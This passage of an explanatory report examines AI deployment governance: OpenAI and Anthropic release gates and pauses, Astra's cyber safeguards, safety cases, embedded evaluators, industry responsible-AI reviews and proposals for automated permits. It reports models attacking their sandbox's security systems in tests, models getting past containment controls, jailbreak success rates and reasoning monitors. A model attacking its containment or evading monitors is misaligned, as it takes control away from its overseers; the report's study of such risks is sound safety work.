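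The clause is defensible because keeping OpenAI's model off the market prevents few attacks if anyone can already get the same help with a cyberattack from a competitor's unguarded model. But OpenAI decides whether its own conditions are met, and it would do so just after a rival's launch, when D, the cost of delay in the earlier inequality, is unusually high.

OpenAI can also rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was doing so in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered the original, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's duties under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier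 Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company reviews that document at least once a year and that executives such as the general counsel can propose updates. OpenAI can therefore change either document shortly before a launch, though SB 53 would require it to publicly justify a change to the Frontier Governance Framework.

### Reports of shortened testing

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski reported in the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk into about a week. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. A member of the preparedness team conceded that the schedule had been tight but said the tests were sufficient. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners"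 but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

The GPT-4o system card, which OpenAI published in August 2024, describes a longer process for a different kind of testing. More than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June. This does not contradict the *Post*, because the outside testers had about ten weeks before the launch to look for many kinds of problems, while the preparedness team had to assess the most severe risks in a nearly finished model. The outside testing continued for six weeks after the announcement, too late to influence it, although OpenAI had not yet released the new voice features that some of those tests covered.

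In April 2025, Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's staff and outside groups now had days to test new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. Some testers of o3, a model then close to release, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, and The Decoder reports that he credited automation.

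Automation works well for tests with fixed questions, since a computer can run thousands of them overnight. It seems less useful for the kind of discovery the GPT-4 tester described, where someone has to think of a new question after seeing a strange result. Both newspapers relied heavily on unnamed sources, and neither showed that OpenAI had released a model that failed a required test. Their reports do show that the framework sets no minimum time for testing, so OpenAI can shorten the tests to meet a fixed launch date without breaking any rule.

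### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. But from 2024, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard. About a week earlier, it had narrowed that standard to exclude some insiders with sophisticated access. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that a company should not weaken a standard at the last minute to meet it. Anthropic had recorded the change in the policy's public version history, but the timing supports Greenblatt's point.

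Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping would help nobody if competitors kept going. The company also argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic replaced the commitment with regular risk reports, published safety goals, and outside review in some circumstances. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the openness but worried that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

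Kaplan's argument is strong against an open-ended pause, because a company that paused could lose its place among the leading developers. It is a much weaker reason to drop a promise to wait a few weeks for a particular safeguard. Anthropic could have kept a narrower commitment of that kind, but it chose to make such delays a matter of judgement.

### OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company called the change streamlining before a stock market listing, and that nobody appears to have lost a job.

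OpenAI then denied the report. A spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. Both sides agree that senior people in existing teams now hold these responsibilities, and disagree mainly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

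Who combines the separate risk assessments matters more for a release decision. A model that is moderately good at biology and very good at evading controls might look acceptable to two specialists who each assess one of those risks. If Jain has the time and authority to combine their findings, OpenAI may have lost little. If each specialist reports separately to a product leader with a launch date to meet, the reorganisation has weakened the deployment gate, even though the framework's wording is the same.

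### The safeguards for Astra

OpenAI's strictest published use of its gate was for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that it had. Astra was the first model OpenAI gave that rating.

A model is Critical in this category if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. In tests by experts, Astra got through a hardened browser's defences and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

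OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened two sets of safeguards. One set concerns people who want to use Astra for attacks. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of OpenAI's test attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

That cuts the failures by about four-fifths, but a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

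1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds automated filters and checks on suspicious accounts, so the true risk should be lower. The calculation only shows why a high refusal rate could not justify the release by itself.

The second set concerns unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. With its normal safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI still added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop a task.

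On this evidence OpenAI concluded that it could release Astra, but it initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but if a company was using Astra through its own software, the task would stop.

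OpenAI was not entirely free to skip this work. It had promised safeguards at the Critical level, had told the public that Astra might reach it, and could face a penalty under SB 53 for breaking its framework. But the framework set no minimum refusal rate for Astra, and OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to agree that 91.5 per cent was enough. Each week of delay had clearly been expensive. By 11 September the model was on sale, and demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

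### Pauses and what they cost

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026, both times after models in testing or training had got past the controls meant to contain them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and feedback) for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, stopped training and evaluation of the company's most capable models.

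The company has not said how much either pause cost. It did estimate that the new safeguards' ongoing monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A developer that spent $50 million on computing power for that work would therefore spend about $10 million more on monitoring it.

OpenAI announced the two-week August pause only after it was over, so it could have ended the pause early without breaking a promise to outsiders. By contrast, it had said publicly that the larger run was on hold until there was more evidence about the models' behaviour. Restarting that run without the evidence would have embarrassed the company, but no outsider could have prevented it.

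Anthropic's pauses were easier to see while they were happening. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic was also holding back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

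The six-week pretraining delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continued and staff could keep improving the design of the next model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Holding models back from general release probably hurts Anthropic more immediately, because it has already paid to train them and earns less from them while most customers cannot use them.

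Anthropic can reverse all of these measures. It decides when its filters are good enough, and it described the 14-day wait as an experiment. The company paused nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, so the February change did not rule out slowing down. But the change left outsiders without a published rule for when the company must do so.

A company that stops alone also helps its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and proposed common thresholds that developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. Like the stronger SB 53 that OpenAI had asked for, common thresholds would lower D for each company. Siddiqui reports that Altman had already raised a coordinated pause with staff in September. But OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the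 first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it, so companies could still disagree about either and accuse each other of cheating.

### Safety reviews and safety cases

OpenAI has also moved some of its checks earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to customers. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that a model must pass a safety review of both its behaviour and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

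When OpenAI moves a model from research to staff use, the model gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before that step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions and whether people can follow its reasoning well enough to monitor it. Blocking a model at this stage is easier than in launch week because no customer is waiting yet. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests, publishes the results and adds outside testing for its most capable models.

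OpenAI also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works whether or not the researcher's own program has a stop function, and it cuts off frontier models' output if the control system fails. Like the access key at the hospital, it prevents a research team from ignoring an order to stop. But senior managers control the system, so it offers no protection if they decide to continue.

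The reviews draw on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the foundations of safety cases need rethinking for frontier AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

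An ordinary test report might record that a model passed 48 of 50 tests. A safety case has to explain why those tests support the conclusion. Suppose OpenAI wants to claim that a new model will not secretly undermine its controls when staff use it. It could support this with four narrower claims:

- training did not reward such behaviour
- determined testers could not provoke it
- the model has not attempted it in earlier internal use
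- monitors would notice the reasoning behind an attempt

If testers provoke the behaviour, the second claim fails and the argument depends heavily on the fourth. The fourth also has problems, because the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI researcher, worked on finding out why. A reviewer who can see the whole argument would know to ask about this, but someone reading four separate test reports might miss the connection.

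OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Even in established industries, safety cases can become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company with a release date has a similar reason to assume its model is safe, so somebody outside the project needs to read the case and be willing to reject it.

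### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would assess the company's work from the inside: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Outside testers had usually received a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before release, and because safety depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.

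According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining claims like the four in the example above. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

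Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected evaluations and safety case documents. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and nothing about the internal-only models can be published. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.

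Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its access does not meet that description. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list.

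OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. These answers are fair for a first trial, and a company has good reason to protect trade secrets. But an approved list of employees is a poor way to find those who disagree with management, and they may be the people an assessor most needs to meet.

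The dispute continued after the work began. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, thought OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite finding. A result of "we found no subversion" would mean little if the assessors had seen only a small part of the evidence.

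Employees' willingness to speak openly also matters. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI dismissed all three from its safety and alignment staff in a way that left former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work closely with outside experts. Wang had co-led the safety case programme. Their letter gives one side of the dispute, but the dismissals could make colleagues more cautious whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

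None of the four groups can stop a training run or a release. Transluce can take its concerns directly to the board committee, which has that power, and this is probably the most useful term in its agreement. OpenAI chose the four groups and could decline to renew the arrangement, whereas California's proposed AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators. Transluce plans to publish which of its access requests OpenAI approved and which it refused, so readers can judge how much its conclusions depend on what the company allowed it to see.

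## Product teams: governance checks when a launch date is near

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for releasing their models, and journalists and watchdogs follow each launch closely, but few outsiders would notice how a furniture retailer tested the chatbot on its website. Most of what researchers know about teams like the retailer's comes from anonymous interviews with employees who work on "responsible AI", the industry's usual term for work on fairness, safety, privacy and transparency. Researchers know less about public bodies, because most of these interview studies recruited people from companies.

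### Three early studies

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Participants said fairness work mostly happened when an individual employee pushed for it. One felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no checkpoint where anyone was supposed to speak up. Another, whose competitors released something every week, said the company would die if it spent three years on a product.

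Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Eleven volunteered for responsible-AI work outside their official jobs. The organisations mostly acted when the press or regulators pushed them, and some employees won arguments by asking what would happen if the news site ProPublica found out. In several cases, the organisation set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models already on their way to release.

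*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics staff at technology companies. It identifies three main obstacles: product launches took priority, companies rewarded what they could measure, and frequent reorganisations (one intern had three bosses in three months) broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on.

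All three studies recruited partly through referrals, and most of their participants already cared about the subject. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The interviews are good evidence of how a check can fail, but not of how often checks fail.

### What newer research adds

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Recent studies describe specialist jobs, compulsory checklists and internal audits, whereas earlier ones mostly describe improvisation. But more than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. That count measures how often researchers report the problem, not how many companies have it. Interviews were the most common method,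 used in 106 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Nobody has good figures on how many more faults a team misses when its deadline is close.

Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems, such as those that score loan applicants. Generative AI is harder to check because it can produce so many answers, and practitioners told researchers they struggled to define a "fair" one. Responsibility is also more spread out. A retailer's chatbot may run on one company's model inside another company's software, and none of the three can see everything needed for a full test.

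Research on AI agents has only started. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had built agents, most commonly for customer support and IT. IBM had an AI ethics board and governance software, but the study did not directly assess how well these covered risks specific to agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed agents from the outside. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. The developers may have run tests and kept the results private, but a customer with a launch date must still either test the agent or trust the supplier.

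### Review after the main decisions

Suppose the furniture retailer wants an AI agent answering customers and issuing refunds by 20 November, before the Christmas rush. The responsible-AI reviewer first sees the agent on 10 November and thinks it should draft refunds for staff to approve instead of paying them itself.

In September, following her suggestion might have taken a few days. By November, the engineers have connected the agent to the payment system, and the retailer has hired fewer seasonal staff because it expects the agent to do the work. Following the same suggestion now means missing the season. Ali and colleagues heard that teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model but before deploying it, then rushed to make changes, if they could make any. This finding rests only on interviews.

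One interviewee, an ethics specialist, asked why teams went to review so late. The simplest answer is that nobody made them go earlier. Teams that expect criticism also have a reason to delay the review.

### Reviewers who depend on goodwill

The retailer's reviewer cannot test the agent without help from the engineers who built it, and the product manager controls those engineers' time. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that they got things done through persuasion and friendships. One said she had to message engineers for help but could not do so too often. Some staff worked closely with friendly teams and gave up on indifferent ones, so the teams least willing to cooperate get the least review.

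Some direct observation supports this. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on 11 governance and project meetings at one technology organisation, watched four working sessions and interviewed five people. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates and checklists, but found that staff resistance to using them was the more pressing problem. The study covers only one organisation, but the researchers saw the meetings themselves and did not have to rely on an advocate's memory of them.

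Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses "ethics suppression" to describe cases where a review process exists but has little effect on decisions. The term is useful, but the evidence is weak because Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company documents, public statements and reports, which show little about whether anyone listened to a reviewer.

### Rewards for launching

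A product manager's incentives can differ from the company's. Suppose a two-week delay for extra tests would cost the retailer $50,000, and launching without them carries a one-in-five chance of $400,000 in wrongly paid refunds. The expected loss from launching without them is $80,000, so the company should wait. But the product manager gets a $10,000 bonus for launching on 20 November and pays none of the refunds.

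Participants in all three early studies described incentives like this. A trust and safety employee told Ali and colleagues that quarterly goals get in the way no matter how much people want to do a good job. Some volunteers in Rakova and colleagues' study struggled to fit their work into their performance reviews. An intern whose company made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose less by slowing its product down than by not doing so. He never saw strong enough proof, and the product team apparently did not have to prove the opposite.

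The evidence for this mechanism also comes from interviews. Many studies report it, but their interviewees and questions were similar, so their agreement is weaker evidence than one might expect from so many papers.

### Documents that fit the decision

A reviewer with only two days can still fill in a form, even without time to do a proper review. Deng and colleagues found repeated reports that teams treated documentation as a compliance task and that practitioners worried their work was becoming box-ticking because they lacked the time to do it properly. Madaio and colleagues heard a related fear about checklists. One participant said that companies reward product managers in a way that encourages them to look as though they have done the right thing.

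Two studies in Deng and colleagues' review come closer to documenting this in practice. In one, from 2023, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. In the other, from 2020, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and explained away suspicious behaviour by a model. Neither study shows that anyone wrote a report after deciding to launch, but both show people using evidence to defend a model when they should have been testing it.

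Surgery has better data on whether completing forms changes results. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after eight hospitals introduced a safety checklist with training and support. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had pressed hospitals to adopt such checklists. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance, even though the hospitals reported very high compliance. A high completion rate is therefore poor evidence that a check works, although the Ontario study covered only a few months before and after the change and could have missed a slow improvement.

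### Exceptions that become routine

The evidence from AI teams is thinnest here. None of the three early studies counted how often teams skipped a required check. The closest finding is a remark by one of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees. Their team built prototypes for particular regions and had to keep reminding people that the prototypes were not meant for wider use. Others would call a model complete while the team was still validating it. US agencies could use the pilot exemption similarly.

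The mechanism is better established outside AI. Madaio and colleagues describe research on airline pilots who skipped or merged checklist items that seemed to duplicate other checks, and so missed critical actions. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA came to accept damage to the seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets because earlier flights had landed safely, until a seal failed in 1986 and seven astronauts died. She called this acceptance of damage the normalisation of deviance.

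The same could happen at the retailer. If it skips the refund tests for one small update and nothing goes wrong, the next product manager will cite that update as a precedent.

### Changes after release

In interviews and workshops, participants told Madaio and colleagues that their teams tracked revenue, speed and user numbers after a launch, but not fairness, even when they had tested for it beforehand. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners find it hard to keep documents up to date when models change quickly.

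*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) explains why one check before launch isn't enough. An AI system's behaviour depends on its code, data, model, prompts and computing environment. The system passes a gate if each measured quality stays within a set limit on chosen test cases. But conditions change, as with the triage tool's winter patients, so a system can fall below the standard even if nobody has changed it.

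Frequent releases create another problem, because a test on a sample of cases sometimes passes a bad system by luck. Alenezi calls a gate statistically sound if a bad system's chance of passing is no more than a small number δ. Suppose δ is 0.05, and the retailer's team keeps retesting the same faulty agent on fresh samples until it passes. The chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts could be as high as 40 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for repeated attempts to trick Astra. A team in a hurry will want to try again, so the gate should limit the number of attempts or require the team to show what it has fixed since the last one.

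An agent can also become riskier without any new software. In January the retailer might raise the agent's refund limit from $50 to $500, which an employee could do in a settings menu. Cuneo and colleagues propose evaluating every change in what an agent is allowed to do. They have not yet tested their method in a real organisation, but the retailer could easily adopt this part by sending permission changes to the reviewer as well as new versions.

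### What people say has helped

Ali and colleagues report that interviewees had good experiences when they joined a project at the idea stage, because their suggestions could still shape it. Sometimes the right suggestion was not to use AI at all, which is very hard to accept ten days before a launch. Participants in the checklist study wanted reviews to happen when the team already stopped work, such as during an existing design meeting. One said that teams under pressure first drop the tasks outside the official process.

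An official check can still be done badly. Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, healthcare and human resources in which organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

Authority outside the product line has more evidence to support it, though still not much. One participant in Madaio and colleagues' study recalled that teams at first would not hold up a release over accessibility checks, which make sure that disabled people can use a product, but later "definitely" did. Because there was a clear list of requirements, an objection counted even if only one person raised it. This is one person's recollection, but it describes a check that began to stop launches inside a real company.

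Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups recommended a veto that nobody could overrule, held at levels from employees up to the board. Few companies seem to have gone that far. Deng and colleagues found that algorithm review boards were rare and that existing ones often lacked clear authority. Whoever holds the veto also has to be senior enough to use it. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees left his company partly because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they resented it.

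None of these studies tested sign-off by a named executive, though the idea is popular. The closest support is an employee's account of a chief technology officer telling staff to think about ethics. The employee called this "magic" because someone with authority had finally said it. Sign-off is also a weak check if the executive has the same targets as the product manager, as the retailer's head of online sales would.

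Outside pressure helps too. Practitioners in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed got money and staff by pointing to legal risk or to customers who had asked how a system worked. Some companies expected a law and began building review processes before it took effect.

### The case against more gates

Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva. He had never consulted the company's fairness team. He said that small teams could not keep auditing every product, that each product team had its own standards, and that the company already reviewed launches. He added that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics, however, had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

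He is probably too confident in the company's own checks, but he is right about the workload. Suppose the retailer starts 120 AI projects a year and a full review takes 30 hours. Reviewing them all would take 3,600 hours, or about two full-time employees. If a reviewer instead spent an hour sorting each project and fully reviewed only the 15 riskiest, the work would take 570 hours. A low-risk project, such as a tool that suggests names for sofas, could go ahead the same day. Deng and colleagues report that leading firms now check AI tools against risk thresholds before deployment. However, no one has properly measured whether sorting by risk catches as many serious faults as reviewing everything. Sorting would fail if product managers did it, since they could label the refund agent low-risk.

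Research on ordinary software gives the critics more support. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim used surveys of software professionals to compare ways of approving changes. Approval by a manager or board outside the team was associated with slower releases but not with the share of changes that failed. However, they counted a change as failed if it caused something like an outage, which engineers notice quickly. A hiring tool that rejects too many older applicants can run for years without anyone recording a failure, so the finding is a weaker argument against outside review for that kind of harm.

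Delay can also push staff towards unapproved tools. Demand for generative AI is high: about four in five respondents to *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) used it, and 65 per cent of those users did so every day. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people for Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78 per cent of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. Microsoft has an interest in the subject because it sells AI tools to employers. The figure also does not show that slow reviews were the cause, since many of these people may have worked for employers that offered no AI tool.

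Still, the complaint about slow approval is plausible, and the delay affects safety as well as convenience. If the retailer takes three months to approve a writing assistant, some of its staff will paste customers' complaints into a personal chatbot account. The retailer then has no logs of what they shared and no way to switch the tool off.

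## Proposals for permits and automated checks before deployment

Software can do some of the checking that the furniture retailer's reviewer has no time for. It can block the release of a new version until the required tests have passed, regardless of what the product manager has promised. Other proposals would require government permission before launch. The most ambitious would combine the two in a permit that computers can read and enforce.

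### The AI Deployment Authorisation Score

In January 2026 Saparning proposed the AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS) to fill the gap he sees in existing standards. It assesses a deployment, not a model, and starts from a description with six parts:

S = (M, D, A, H, C, U)

M is the model, D its data, A the actions the system can take, H the role of the people who work with it, C the means of controlling and stopping it, and U the intended use. For the hospital's triage tool, A would be ranking patients and C would include the access key. If the hospital later let the tool send patients home, A would change and the old permission would no longer cover the tool, even if the model stayed the same. The result also depends on the jurisdiction, so a tool could pass in one country and fail in another.

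The applicant then assembles an evidence bundle of test reports, data records, security attestations and monitoring plans. For each file, software computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the contents. Before any scoring, a sufficiency check confirms that every required type of document is present, the hashes match and the documents are consistent. If something is missing, the system either denies the application or refers it to a person.

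Next come five scores from 0 to 100, each with a confidence interval. Suppose the triage tool receives these:

| Dimension | What it covers | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | 82 |
| Alignment | Fit with human goals, professional norms and regulations | 78 |
| Externality | Effects on third parties, such as discrimination | 90 |
| Control | Whether people can reliably override or stop the system | 61 |
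| Auditability | Completeness of logs and records | 88 |

The average is 79.8. If the regulator has set a threshold of 70 for every dimension, the tool still fails, because the lowest score decides:

min(82, 78, 90, 61, 88) = 61 < 70

This rule is sensible for a hospital, because good record-keeping does not help a nurse who cannot switch the tool off. For safety-critical uses, the bottom of each confidence interval must also clear the threshold, so a Control score of 73, plus or minus five, would fail too. Saparning allows a weighted average for low-risk administrative systems.

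The possible outcomes are approval, approval with conditions, and denial. An approved system gets a digitally signed certificate that records its permitted scope, the version of the rules, any conditions, an expiry date, and a hash of the whole assessment. The authority can suspend or revoke the certificate if a serious incident occurs, the evidence proves inaccurate, the system changes beyond its permitted scope, or the thresholds rise. A public log shows each revocation to regulators, insurers, and operators at the same time.

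### Faults in the score

Saparning defines Risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, and Externality as the magnitude of effects on third parties. Both measure harm, so higher numbers should be worse, but the rule requires high numbers. Read literally, the rule would take away a hospital's certificate if it made its tool safer and cut the Risk score from 82 to 20. He presumably means a scale on which 100 is safest, as in the example above, but a specification that machines are supposed to execute needs to define that scale explicitly.

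A harder problem is the lack of an agreed test for producing the numbers. Saparning refers to "standardised test suites" without specifying any, and reports no trial of the score on a real system. One competent assessor might give the triage tool 61 for Control and another 74, and the decision would depend on which assessor the hospital had hired. Aircraft certification, his main comparison, rests on physical measurements. A wing must generally withstand one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service, and nobody has an equivalent figure for "alignment".

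Saparning also overstates what hashing can do by claiming that a hash mismatch would expose a fake audit. A mismatch would expose only an audit that someone altered after submitting it. If a vendor submits an invented test report, the hash will still match. Signatures have the same limit, since they show who signed a certificate but not whether its contents are true. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and produced hundreds of false certificates with valid signatures.

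The DigiNotar case also shows that revocation is effective when other software enforces it. Browser makers stopped trusting the company's certificates, browsers warned users away from sites that relied on them, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks. An ADAS certificate would need similar enforcement, such as a patient-records system that refuses access to any tool without a valid certificate. Even then, a hospital would need a way to keep working if a tool's certificate were revoked overnight.

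Saparning expects insurers to do most of the enforcement by refusing to cover systems without a certificate. That would raise L, the other losses a company expects from launching. But he names no insurer that has agreed, and insurers that compete for customers may not insist on one. He is also open about the commercial appeal of running such a scheme, including "regulatory lock-in". His model is the way Boeing "controls certification workflows" with the US aviation regulator. The example is unfortunate because two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation criticised the regulator for delegating too much certification work to Boeing's own employees.

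### Governance as code

A less ambitious approach, governance as code, builds on tools that programmers already use. Most software companies release through an automated pipeline. When a programmer submits a change, the pipeline builds the program, runs tests and stops if one fails. Governance as code adds rules about evidence to the pipeline. For example, the retailer's pipeline could block its refund agent unless a test report exists for that exact version, is less than 14 days old, and shows no more than one wrong refund in 1,000.

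Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turned parts of the EU's AI Act into 43 checks of this kind for generative AI:

| When the check runs | What it covers | Checks | Main articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before deployment | Origin of the data | 7 | 10, 11, 53 |
| Before deployment | Risk register | 8 | 9 |
| At the deployment gate | Resistance to attacks | 9 | 15 |
| At the deployment gate | Bias and labelling of outputs | 5 | 10, 13, 50 |
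| While in use | Human oversight | 7 | 14 |
| While in use | Logs | 7 | 12 |

Some checks are simple. Article 53 requires the supplier of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, so the pipeline looks for a machine-readable summary and fails if there is none. Others need a number that the Act does not give. Article 15 requires "appropriate" robustness, which Paul and Nandy turn into a minimum pass rate on a set of attacks:

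τ = max(floor, baseline − δ)

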